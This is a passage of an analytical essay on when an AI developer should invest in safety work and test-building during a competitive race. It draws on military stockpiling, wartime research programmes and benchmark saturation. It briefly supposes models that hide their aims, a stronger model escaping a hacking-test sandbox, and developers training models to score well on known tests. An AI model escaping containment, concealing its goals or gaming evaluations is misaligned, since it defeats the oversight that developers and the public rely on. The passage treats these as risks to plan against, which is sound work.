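No comparable record exists for AI, so people use forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. These are imperfect estimates of the contest's length, because developers could agree to stop sooner or keep competing for customers long after one of them has built a system that outperforms human experts.

Forecasters disagree widely. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within five years, which corresponds to a constant ending rate of about 4.5 per cent a year and an average wait of 22 years. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts is 2030, about four years away. With a constant ending rate, that median would imply a rate of about 17 per cent a year and about a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than 25 years. He puts that chance at 10 per cent, so his forecast looks more like the mixture of short and long contests.

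That 10 per cent raises the average wait considerably. A one-in-ten chance of waiting at least 25 years adds at least 2.5 years, and the 40 per cent chance of an arrival between the median and that point adds at least another 1.6. The average wait is therefore at least four years even on Kokotajlo's forecast. He and Ord disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive, but under the simple rule both forecasts support an investment that pays for itself in two years. Only someone who was certain of an early date, such as the end of 2027, would have to reject it.

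Older forecasts put the end of the contest much further away. In October 2022, Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, gave a median of 2040 for AGI, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2030 and the same chance that it would come after 2072. A survey of 174 experts had given the same median about eight years earlier. If 2030 had come without AGI and the Metaculus forecasters had learned nothing else, their median would have moved to somewhere between 2040 and 2072, still at least ten years away.

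AI developers can also see how capable their systems are, whereas generals can't measure how much of a war is left and have few clues besides how long it has lasted. If the AI race ends at a certain level of capability, another year of fast progress brings the end closer, and the ending rate rises.

Developers can also misjudge how much time is left by looking at their progress so far. In the 18-month sprint that Gan models, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, then covers the other half in three. A developer that expected both halves to take equally long would think it had 15 months left when it had only three. The sprint is an illustration and starts only when AI can automate that engineering, so developers can't use it to estimate the time left from today. But it suggests they should prepare for progress to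 be faster near the end than in the middle.

### Why safety work is different

The model assumes that a unit of output is equally useful at any time before the contest ends and useless afterwards. This is only roughly true of shells, because the intensity of fighting varies greatly. Clauset and colleagues found that the annual death toll in a war was about as likely to increase tenfold from one year to the next as to fall to a tenth. Neither part of the assumption holds for safety work, which is more useful at some times than others and can remain useful after the contest ends.

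Safety work has to be ready before the most dangerous stage. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of the sprint. A two-year study that starts with the sprint would finish six months after the sprint ends. To be ready for those last three months, it would have to start nine months before the sprint. Slowing down gains little time, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Halving the share that goes to capability research stretches the sprint from 18 months to only 22, and the study would still be late.

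This can favour investment, though it sounds like an argument for dropping slow work. Suppose a researcher could stop checking models for a month to build a tool that then saves a twenty-fourth of a researcher-month every month. The tool would take two years to save as much time as it took to build. In an 18-month sprint it would save only three quarters of that time, so under the simple rule it isn't worth building.

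The rule gives a different answer if checking is worth more when there is more danger to catch. If the first quarter of the hazard is spread evenly over 15 months and the rest evenly over the last three, each early month carries 1.7 per cent of the total hazard and each of the last three carries 25 per cent. A researcher who builds the tool in the first month gives up a month of checking against 1.7 per cent of the hazard. In return, the developer gets a twenty-fourth of a month's extra checking in every month of the sprint. Over the whole sprint, that is equivalent to a month of checking against 4.2 per cent of the hazard, or 2.5 times what the researcher gave up.

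On these figures, building such tools is worthwhile until month 15, when it abruptly becomes better to spend every hour on checking. This assumes the tools still work on the last and strongest models. If they don't, their benefit falls to about 60 per cent of that of the checking given up to build them. A developer should therefore prefer general methods to tools fitted to its current model. It also needs to do some checking during the first 15 months, since a quarter of the danger falls in that time.

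Safety work can also be useful after the contest, whereas a shell factory loses most of its value at the armistice. If capacity will be worth V more years of use after the contest, the organisation should invest until the time left plus V equals the payback period. In the five-year example, V = 1 moves the switch from year 3 to year 4. If V is two years or more, the organisation should invest everything except what it needs to survive, up to the end of the contest.

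V has to account for the chance that the work is never used. A method of detecting hidden aims might be useful for four years after the race, but if there is only a one in four chance that the winner adopts it and no catastrophe happens first, V is one year. Publishing the method would improve those odds. The estimate still favours investing for longer than the simple rule suggests.

### Models of when to fund safety research

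Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project relied on the survey with a median of 2040, and on a median of 2050 among leading AI researchers. He advised spending the next ten years mainly on finding the right direction, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He thought an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

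Those ten years ended in 2024. If advanced AI may be only a few years away, the same reasoning favours specific research, because recruits have less time to recruit others and the danger is close enough to see more clearly. Ord was unsure how far ahead research must start if it has to be done in stages, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. The developer's study is about that long.

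A reader of the essay objected that a field can't grow without real research to attract people, and that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning does not. Ord had already accepted that early research could help in these ways, so the disagreement was about how much of it to do.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether researchers should prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years or in the five decades after that. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher-year is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years as on one that will receive 1,000. Many other people will have time to work on the problem if AI comes late, but only those already in the field can help if it comes soon.

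He compared the value of the two kinds of work by multiplying three ratios, each of early AI to late AI except the last:

value ratio = relative probability × relative relevance of work done now × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, they make work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late AI. But this leaves out how today's research attracts more research and makes the whole field grow. A second model, which included this growth, made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two.

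The individual estimates varied so much that the medians are weak evidence. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates makes work on late AI about eight times as valuable as work on early AI, while multiplying the highest makes work on early AI 153 times as valuable as work on late AI. The argument about neglected short deadlines is more reliable than these figures. It supports favouring quick safety work in a short race, but not moving safety researchers to other work.

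Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast a charitable funder should spend its money. Unspent money earns a return. Money spent adds to a stock of research or to a stock of influence over developers, both of which lose value over time. The chance that AGI goes well rises with these stocks along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success over all the dates on which AGI might arrive. These are the average shares of its capital that it should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

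| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

Actual spending at the time was at most about 3 per cent a year. The gain from changing the spending schedule was large if AGI was close and small if it was far away and safety was hard. With a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule scored 39 per cent higher than spending a constant 4 per cent a year, but with a median of 2050 and hard safety it scored less than 2 per cent higher. Cook and Corlouer generally advised against saving for a late arrival when an early one was likelier, unless the safety problem was so hard that no amount of spending before an early arrival would make much difference.

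The model also allowed for a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is close. If a funder could spend 10 per cent of its money in the six months after such a warning, its score rose by 36 per cent. The funder also spent more before the warning, rather than saving its money until then.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who chose the values, says he sometimes spent only five minutes on one. It mostly leaves out research that other people pay for, which the two consider its biggest weakness. They also seem to have miscalculated how fast research goes out of date. They guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050, but spread the loss over 38 years instead of 28. Over 28 years, their guess implies a loss of 4 to 16 per cent a year, but they used 3 per cent.

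A developer has less reason to wait than its funder does, because researchers' time can't be saved and invested the way money can. Saved money can also be lost. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in the wider charitable movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month.

Gan's 2026 model of the race holds each developer's safety spending constant for the whole sprint, so it can be used to compare a small share with a large one but not to work out the best timing. It shares an important assumption with Cook and Corlouer's model, that quadrupling the resources makes safety research only about one and a half times as fast.

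This means a late rush takes far more resources. To do two years' research in one year, Cook and Corlouer's funder would have to spend about ten times as much per year, or five times as much in total. Gan's developer would need nine times the computing power for safety. If the same returns applied to people, a developer that delayed its two-year study until only one year was left would need about 150 researchers instead of fifteen. Both models assume these returns rather than measure them, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the returns could be much better. At the favourable end of their range, the developer would still need 48 of its fifty researchers, in the year when it most needed them to check its models.

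## Stockpiles, capacity and the supply of new tests

An organisation that doesn't know how long a contest will last can stockpile finished items or keep the capacity to make more. A stockpile is available immediately but runs out, while capacity takes time to start but can keep producing for as long as the contest lasts. An AI developer faces this choice with its tests, which need replacing as models become too capable for them.

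### How much to store

Suppose that being one shell short costs an army c, and having one shell left over costs it h. Another shell is worth storing if the chance that the army will need it, multiplied by c, is greater than the chance that it won't, multiplied by h. The army should therefore add to its stock until the probability that the stock is large enough reaches:

c / (c + h)

This is called the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply it to a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and clears leftovers in January for $40. A missed sale costs the shop $25 and a leftover costs it $15, so it should stock enough to have at least a 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5 per cent, chance of meeting all demand. There is a 45 per cent chance that six ornaments will be enough and a 75 per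 cent chance that seven will, so the shop should order seven.

If a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus of the same size, an army should stock enough shells to have a 4/5 probability of lasting the whole war. It should therefore plan for the 80th percentile of war length. Suppose it fires 10,000 shells a month in a war that lasts one year on average, and that the chance of the war ending in the next month is the same however long it has already lasted. The 80th percentile is then about 19 months, so the army needs about 193,000 shells, compared with 120,000 if it planned for the average length.

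The army needs a much larger stock when the ending rate is uncertain too. Suppose a contest is equally likely to be of a kind that lasts one year on average or a kind that lasts ten. Half of such contests end within 1.8 years, but one in five lasts longer than 9.2 years. To cover the other four in five at the same rate of fire, the army would need 1.1 million shells, and it would probably never use most of them.

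### What the rule leaves out

Stored goods can lose their value. *Newsvendor Problem* (2019), an article by the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, compares a seller of nuts with a seller of strawberries. Nuts keep, so a leftover bag costs little and the seller should store plenty. Unsold strawberries rot, which raises h, so the seller may do best to plan on selling out. If h rose from a quarter of c to one and a half times c, the army in the one-year example would cover only 40 per cent of cases, and its stock would fall from 19 months' supply to six.

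The rule also assumes that nothing can replace the stock once it runs out. If the army has a factory that can match its rate of fire six months after the war begins, the stock has to last only six months, so the army needs 60,000 shells instead of 193,000. Keeping the factory on standby is worthwhile if it costs less than buying and storing the other 133,000. A factory that took two years to start would not reduce the stock needed, although it would help in the 14 per cent of wars that lasted longer than that.

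A rival may also react to the stock. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977) shows this with a model prompted by the oil embargo of the 1970s. In each period, a cartel sets a price, consumers buy what they want, and the importing country's government decides how much to store. A stock reduces what the country will have to buy later, so the cartel does best to charge less then.

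In a version with two periods and 5 per cent interest, the government stores a little over half of what consumers would use in a period if there were no stock. The cartel then charges 3.4 per cent more in the first period and 27.6 per cent less in the second. The importing country gains 7.7 per cent after paying for the stock, and the cartel gains 6 per cent because it sells more at the start. No private trader would buy at a high price and sell at a low one like this, but the government benefits because the lower price applies to everything its citizens buy.

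The gain to the importing country rises to 48.5 per cent over twenty periods. However, the players know the number of periods from the start, so the model can't show how to manage a stock when nobody knows how long the trouble will last.

It does show why countries may store too little. If two equal importing countries decide separately, together they store less than 60 per cent of what one united country would. Each benefits from the lower price whether or not it paid for the stock, and countries that store nothing gain proportionately more than those that hold stocks.

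### Using a stock when the length is unknown

Teisberg's *A Dynamic Programming Model of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (1981) worked out when the United States should buy oil for its reserve and when it should sell. Dynamic programming compares the value of using something now with the value of keeping it for each situation that might follow. The software company GAMS credits Teisberg's article in its small worked example, *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*.

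In the example, the oil market is either normal or disrupted. A normal period has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disruption, and a disruption has a 50 per cent chance of continuing for another period. The average disruption therefore lasts two periods, but one in eight lasts more than three. A disruption removes 11 of the usual 110 units of supply, which raises the price from about $35 a barrel to $55 if the government releases nothing.

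Suppose the government has 12 units in reserve when a disruption begins. If it releases 11, the price returns to $35, but only one unit is left. The next period's price is then equally likely to be $35 or $53, for an average of $44, so the government has released too much. If it releases six, today's price is $43 and next period's is $39 on average, so it has released too little. The two prices are about equal when it releases eight and keeps four. This calculation covers only prices, whereas the full example also includes losses to consumers and the cost of refilling the reserve. But as a general rule, it is sensible to use much of the stock early, because the disruption may end soon, and to keep some in case it doesn't.

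The example assumes that the size of the reserve does not affect the chance of a disruption. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that a large reserve could make an embargo less likely. Every importer would then benefit, so each would again have a reason to let the others pay. Teisberg found that the value of a reserve depends heavily on how oil supply responds.

### Germany's nitrate shortage

Before the First World War, explosives makers got most of their nitrogen from nitrates mined in Chile. Germany took 32.9 per cent of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and none from 1915, because the British navy had cut off the trade (Bastias Saavedra, 2014, *Nitrate*).

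Sutton, writing in *Chemistry World*, thinks Germany would have run short even without the blockade, because imports on the peacetime scale would have been inadequate. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, dates the surge in demand to September 1914, when the armies reached a stalemate. British production gives an idea of the increase. It rose from 50,000 tons of powder and explosives in 1914 to more than 1.86 million in 1917, about 37 times as much. A planner who had correctly predicted the length of the war, but assumed that armies would use explosives at the pre-war rate, would still have stored far too little.

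Germany was saved by capacity that chemical companies had built for another purpose, making fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. BASF was already looking for a method in 1900. It abandoned one approach in 1908 and another, based on electric arcs, in 1911, before it succeeded with Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia. Its plant at Oppau made 40 tons of ammonia a day in its first year, according to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. German factories also made about 30,000 tons a year of cyanamide, another nitrogen fertiliser.

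By late 1914 the army was short of ammunition, and the government gave ammonia production the highest priority. BASF's own history, *1914*, describes how Oppau began turning ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Wilhelm Ostwald had already developed a method for this.

Bastias Saavedra repeats a claim that Germany would have lost the war by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen. Nobody can test that, and Germany might have diverted more nitrogen from farming or rationed its shells. But if it had only started the research in August 1914, it could hardly have had a working plant in time, since BASF had needed more than a decade. The research was also a good investment if peace lasted, because farmers would buy the fertiliser. A safety method has the same advantage if it is useful both during a race and after it.

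Countries that could still import nitrates needed such capacity much less. Travis notes that Germany's enemies could not match its chemical industry but continued to ship nitrates from Chile despite submarine attacks.

### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States was making about 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. The US Army set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in the middle of that year, more than three years after the invasion, it was making about 40,000. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them by the deadline.

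*Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study for an American defense research institute, describes similar delays when the United States expanded its arms production for the Second World War. Planners expected the expansion to take 18 months, but it took several years. The country also had more time than an army already at war would have, because it built and started running most of its new munitions plants before it joined the fighting.

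Hacker still concludes that the pre-war planning was valuable, though far from perfect. The military worked out which goods and materials would be scarce, bought tools for its arsenals and paid for studies of how to manufacture weapons. It also placed "educational orders", small purchases that gave companies practice in making something the army might later need in bulk. He recommends doing this again, and simplifying weapons so that more factories can make them.

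An army still needs a stock of shells, because it has to fight with what it has until the factories are ready. If they take three years instead of the expected 18 months, it needs twice as many.

### Why test sets run out

A whole set of finished tests can lose its value at once, unlike a stockpile of shells, which is used up one by one. This happens when a new model solves nearly all of the tests, or when the questions and answers get into developers' training data. Some tests also turn out to have been faulty from the start. By 2026, each of these problems had affected a well-known AI test.

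METR's tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The suite had too few long tasks to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60, a difference that could matter a great deal to someone deciding how closely to monitor the model.

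FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers, and in June 2026, 11 months after Tier 4 came out, it published a corrected set with 43 problems in that tier. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, or 42 of the 43 problems, and went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, about three months after publishing the corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

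SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen the problems before it released the set of 500 in 2024. In February 2026 it announced that the set was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so some of the apparent room for improvement was error in the test.

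A saturated test can still show whether a smaller model has caught up, or whether a change to a strong model has made it worse. But it can no longer measure how far a developer's best model has advanced, which is what the developer most needs to know before a release.

### Spare tests

Keeping spare test suites helps with some of these problems. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and needs eight months to build a new suite. Each release has an even chance of exposing the current suite, for example because someone publishes the answers. Over those eight months, the developer has a 25 per cent chance of needing no spare suite, a 50 per cent chance of needing one and a 25 per cent chance of needing two. If being one suite short is four times as bad as having one too many, the developer should keep enough spares to cover at least 80 per cent of cases. One spare covers only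 75 per cent, so it should keep two. If it could build a suite in four months, one spare would be enough.

This calculation works for leaks, because a spare suite that nobody has seen is still good after the old one leaks, but it doesn't work when models become too capable for the suite. If a model can do 16-hour tasks, ten spare suites of 16-hour tasks all become useless at once, and the developer needs someone who can write harder tests.

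A developer could stockpile tests that are much too hard for current models, but nobody can easily check them. Epoch's experience suggests that mistakes in a hard problem may go unnoticed until a model or a person can solve it. The developer would also have to guess which abilities will matter, and a stock of difficult mathematics problems would be of little use if the next danger were a model that hides its aims.

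Competing developers react to tests, too. Once a published test is well known, they have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and scores may then rise faster than the ability the test was meant to measure. Keeping the test secret reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Like Nichols and Zeckhauser's importing countries, a single developer also has little reason to pay for something all its rivals can use. Developers could share the cost through an outside evaluator that keeps one secret test suite and uses it to test every developer's models.

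### Capacity on standby

The most expensive part of a long test may be measuring how long people take to do it. METR's HCAST suite, published in 2025, had 189 tasks. Skilled people made 563 timed attempts at them, called human baselines, which took more than 1,500 hours in total.

Longer tasks need far more of this work. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if a developer's model could do 16-hour tasks when work on a test suite began, and the suite took eight months to build, it would need 64-hour tasks just to keep up. To stay useful for another four months, it would need 128-hour tasks, each of which would take a person more than three working weeks.

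If the suite has 30 such tasks and three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 11,520 hours, nearly eight times as long as all those for HCAST. At $150 an hour, the most Chen and colleagues paid for their human researchers' proposals, they would cost about $1.7 million, which is a small sum for a leading developer but about a sixth of the American government evaluation centre's annual budget. This estimate excludes failed attempts, computing power and the cost of writing the tasks.

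Finding enough people could be harder than finding the money. Ninety people could finish the attempts in a little over three weeks. If the developer used only the fifteen researchers from its two-year study, each would make six attempts and the work would take 19 weeks, longer than the time between releases. The researchers also couldn't attempt tasks they had written themselves. A list of qualified people who have agreed to be available at short notice would therefore save more time than a larger budget would.

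Such people need regular practice, for the same reason that the army placed educational orders. The developer could commission six long tasks a year, have people attempt them, and learn which instructions were confusing and which scoring rules failed. At the same hourly rate, the attempts would cost about $350,000 a year. The tasks might soon be out of date, but the writers would still know how to produce new ones. Much of that knowledge would be lost if the group were disbanded. If the developer needed 30 tasks quickly, it would have experienced people to train others.

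Test environments also take time to prepare. Tests of hacking ability need computers that a model can attack without reaching anyone else's. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test of this kind. A stronger model might escape from an environment that contained its predecessor, so the developer would have to keep improving the environment between tests. The developer would also have to protect the questions and answers from the models it tests.

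A developer can bring in outside evaluators faster if it has already agreed terms with them. OpenAI took 65 days to turn Altman's promise of access into signed agreements, more than half of a four-month release cycle. A developer that paid evaluators a regular fee to be available could settle access, confidentiality and security checks in advance. For the public to have good reason to trust the tests, the fee should not depend on the results, and the evaluators would need permission to publish them.

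AI systems may make it cheaper to produce some new tests. They can already write and run code, so they could produce many versions of a task once a person has designed it. This would help most when a test leaks, since a new version could replace the leaked one. It would help less when that kind of task had become too easy or measured the wrong thing.

A developer under pressure can therefore stop adding similar tests to its stockpile without losing much, especially if its models will soon be too capable for them. It should be much more reluctant to break up the team that writes tests. If it needs most of the team for release checks, it could leave a few people to keep designing long tasks, testing the secure environment and staying in touch with the people who would do the baselines. It would have to call the others back months before a new model became too capable for the existing tests.

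## What wartime governments cut and kept

A developer that keeps a few of its test writers and plans to recall the rest has to guess how long the competition will last. Governments in the two world wars and the Cold War made similar guesses about armies, factories, laboratories and flying schools, and historians can compare those guesses with what happened.

### Armies and factories

When Britain entered the First World War in August 1914, many of its ministers expected the fighting to end within months. Lord Kitchener, the new Secretary of State for War, told them it would last at least three years and require an army of millions. Britain had only six infantry divisions ready to send to France. Kitchener at first held two back, and he kept about 500 Indian Army officers who were home on leave to train recruits. He expected the new army to reach full strength in 1917, when the other armies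 would be worn out.

The war lasted four years and three months, and nearly 2.5 million men volunteered before conscription began in 1916. Kitchener was right that the war would be long, but he neglected the need to keep skilled workers in industry. Recruiters took them along with everyone else, and by the middle of 1915 about a fifth of the men in mining and engineering had enlisted. The army ran short of shells that spring, and the government had to bring some of these men back to the factories. A developer could repeat Kitchener's mistake by reassigning the engineers who maintain its test environments to work as testers.

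In the 1930s, German planners argued about whether to arm "in breadth", with as many weapons and trained divisions as possible straight away, or "in depth", by building up the factories and raw materials that would keep an army fighting for years. General Georg Thomas, who ran the economics office of the armed forces' high command, wanted armament in depth.

Historians long believed that Hitler had deliberately chosen breadth because Germany could sustain only a series of quick wars (a "Blitzkrieg strategy"). Tooze, in *chartbook newsletter 25*, rejects this view, whose leading supporter was Alan Milward, and thinks German military planning, economic policy and diplomacy never formed a strategy. Overy, in *The Nazi Economy*, argues that Hitler instead learned from the First World War to prepare more systematically for the next major war.

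Investment records support the idea that Germany was preparing for a long war. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, finds that an investment boom began in 1936 or 1937, aimed mainly at expanding the industries needed for war. Scherner (2012), in *‘Armament in depth’ or ‘armament in breadth’?*, adds that weapons purchases stagnated between 1937 and 1939 while investment in munitions factories grew considerably. The statistics of the time counted many weapons as investment, and by today's definition total investment was not unusually high.

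Germany then went to war before it was ready. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, its planners had been preparing for total war between 1942 and 1944, although Hitler wanted to be able to fight small wars sooner. His attack on Poland in September 1939 brought Britain and France into the war, and by November the shortage of ammunition had become a crisis for Germany's leaders. In the late 1930s, Germany had bought fewer weapons than it could have, to build capacity it expected to need three years later. Hitler chose the date of the attack himself, so the timing was not simply bad luck.

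German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and the middle of 1944, and people usually credit the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Budraß, Scherner and Streb challenge this view in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, using the annual audits of aircraft makers. Part of the explanation may be that plants begun years earlier had come into use. If so, the earlier investment did produce more weapons, but by then Germany was losing.

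In *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, Tooze explains that Britain was slow to respond to Germany's surge in military spending because its long-term strategy relied on a balanced economy and advanced naval and air forces. He thinks the strategy eventually prevailed, though not on its own. It nearly failed in the summer of 1940, after France fell, when Britain had to survive long enough to benefit from it.

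By contrast, the United States tried to build too many factories at once in 1942. The military's programme for 1943 would have cost about $93 billion. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, calculated that the country could not produce that much. New factories needed the same steel, copper and workers as the weapons, and some would have stood idle when finished for lack of materials. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, was so unimpressed by the analysis that he wanted it hidden from "thoughtful men".

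The shortages were already forcing cuts. In July the government had cancelled a half-built shipyard in New Orleans, where the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was to build 200 cargo ships, because it could not spare the steel. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme by 14 per cent, to about $80 billion. The cuts do not seem to have left the country short of capacity. The war lasted almost three more years, but the army was closing some of its ammunition plants by the end of 1943.

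Kuznets noticed that the return on a new factory falls when everyone builds factories at the same time, because the projects compete for the same materials. He was not arguing for a shorter planning horizon. A developer could see similarly falling returns if it trained many new testers at once without adding computing power for their tests.

### Germany's order to stop long research

Early in the war, German leaders tried to stop research that would not produce weapons soon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Goering's Big Bungle* recounts that Hermann Göring, head of the air force, ordered an end to jet engine development in February 1940 because he thought the war would be over by 1941. Only about 35 engineers remained on the programme, and the first large order, for 80 engines, did not come until 1942. *Goering's Big Bungle* suggests that with top priority in 1940, Germany could have had jet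 fighters in service in 1943, but the Messerschmitt Me 262 did not reach combat units until 1944.

According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Hitler gave an order at the outbreak of war to abandon all the major research projects scheduled for the next two years, and this left German technology far behind by 1942, especially in the air.

Neither account proves that the order caused the delay. In late 1940, months after Göring's decision, Junkers first ran the engine that would power the Me 262, so some firms evidently carried on despite the order. Germany was also short of the nickel and chromium needed for heat-resistant engine parts, and the engine was not reliable enough for mass production until 1944. More engineers might have found substitutes sooner, but nobody knows by how much.

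The army's rocket programme shows how a project could survive such orders. In November 1939, during the ammunition shortage, Hitler cut its steel ration from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month. Development continued, and the cut fell mainly on a factory the army was building for the missile later called the V-2, which had not yet flown. The programme's future came into doubt three times in 1940. At the end of September it dropped to third priority, and suppliers began to write that they could not fulfil their contracts. By mid-October the army had secured it a higher priority.

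Neufeld estimates that all this cost only a few months. The head of guidance reported at the end of 1940 that his team had met its goals in almost every area, and Neufeld attributes most of the later delays to the difficulty of the engineering. The rocket had the support of the army's commander-in-chief and of Speer, then Hitler's chief architect, so Neufeld's findings apply less well to projects without such powerful backers.

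Germany also had trouble enforcing any order of priority. Each branch of the armed forces tried to move its own contracts into the top category, until there weren't enough workers and materials even for those. Officials then added new categories above it, and by February 1941 the lower ones had become meaningless and they dropped them. Similarly, if a company treats every release check as urgent, a two-year study can stop getting computing power without anyone cancelling it.

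### The American research office

In June 1940, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that put civilian scientists to work on military problems. A year later the committee became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the OSRD worked.

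The policy of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development was to fund applied research that the armed forces could use during the war, and to rely on existing basic science. James Conant, one of its leaders, believed that the time for basic research was before a crisis. *Science*, Time's wartime profile of the office's director, Vannevar Bush, reports his view that the office's only job was to shorten the war. It adds that even the last of the office's devices had to be ready for use by the summer of 1945. Of the large wartime programmes described here, this one most openly followed the advice to cut work that would not produce results in time.

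Most ideas for weapons research came from specialists who met regularly with officers. The specialists drafted a plan that listed a likely contractor, cost and duration. A committee of senior scientists voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. The office preferred contractors that needed the fewest new staff and buildings. It wrote contracts for short periods, such as six months, on the understanding that it would extend them if the work went well. When nobody knew which method would work, it paid for several at once.

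Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, give its spending for each financial year:

| Year to the end of June | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 6.2 |
| 1942 | 39.6 |
| 1943 | 142.5 |
| 1944 | 162.5 |
| 1945 | 167.5 |
| 1946 | 17.9 |

The total of $536 million was less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war. That figure excludes most of the cost of the atomic bomb, because the army took over the project in 1943. With the $536 million, the office obtained almost 8,000 inventions and helped produce radar sets, malaria treatments, large quantities of penicillin, and a fuze that used radar to explode a shell near its target.

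Although the programme had a strict deadline, its effects lasted for decades. *America, Jump-Started* finds that the programme's funding helped to create clusters of technology companies across the country, and that it affected employment and new businesses until at least the 1970s. Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) gives Boston's electronics industry as an example. It also reports that by 1970 patenting, relative to pre-war levels, was more than 50 per cent higher in America than in Britain or France. That comparison may exaggerate the office's effect, since the war did far more damage to Britain and France. The comparison between American counties is more convincing. Counties with more electronics patents from the programme gained more manufacturing jobs in related industries.

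The effects lasted partly because the office paid for large groups of people to work together. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar, employed more than 4,000 people at its peak. The government closed the office after the war, but many of the people it had trained continued in research, and two of the laboratories it funded still exist. A developer could get some of the same benefit by keeping its long-term researchers together and giving them urgent problems close to their own subject. It would get much less if it spread them across product teams.

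The office also drew on earlier research by others. Its radar programme depended on the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful short radio waves and which British scientists had developed before the collaboration began. By October 1941, 78 per cent of America's leading physicists had worked on the office's projects, and most work in pure science stopped until the end of the war. This pause of four or five years did no obvious harm, but a country that stopped most pure science for decades would have less new science to apply.

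Bush did not want the wartime rule to continue. He argued for public funding of basic research in peacetime in his report to the president, *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). According to a history from the National Academies Press, he wanted Congress to fund the new research body directly, so that scientists would be free from political pressure. He also thought the country had started its military research too late. He told Time that there would probably have been no war if the country had been "on our toes in war technology ten years ago".

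Short contracts and a deadline could work well for the developer if a method for detecting hidden aims resembles radar in 1940, when the main device already existed and engineers had to make it useful. If nobody yet understands how such aims would appear inside a model, the developer is still at the stage that Conant thought should come before the crisis.

### Pilot training

Air forces had to choose between using experienced pilots in combat and as instructors. The table shows approximately how many hours a new pilot flew in training.

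| Period | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| October 1942 to June 1943 | 205 | 270 |
| July 1943 to June 1944 | 170 | 320 |
| July 1944 to the end of the war | 110 | 360 |

Until the autumn of 1942, German pilots received about 240 hours of training. The air force then took aircraft and instructors from its flying schools to supply the army surrounded at Stalingrad, and lost nearly 500 transport aircraft in the attempt. It had also drawn on the schools in earlier emergencies. Each time the need was urgent, and the effect on training came months later. Poorly trained pilots died sooner, so squadrons asked for replacements faster and the schools shortened their courses again.

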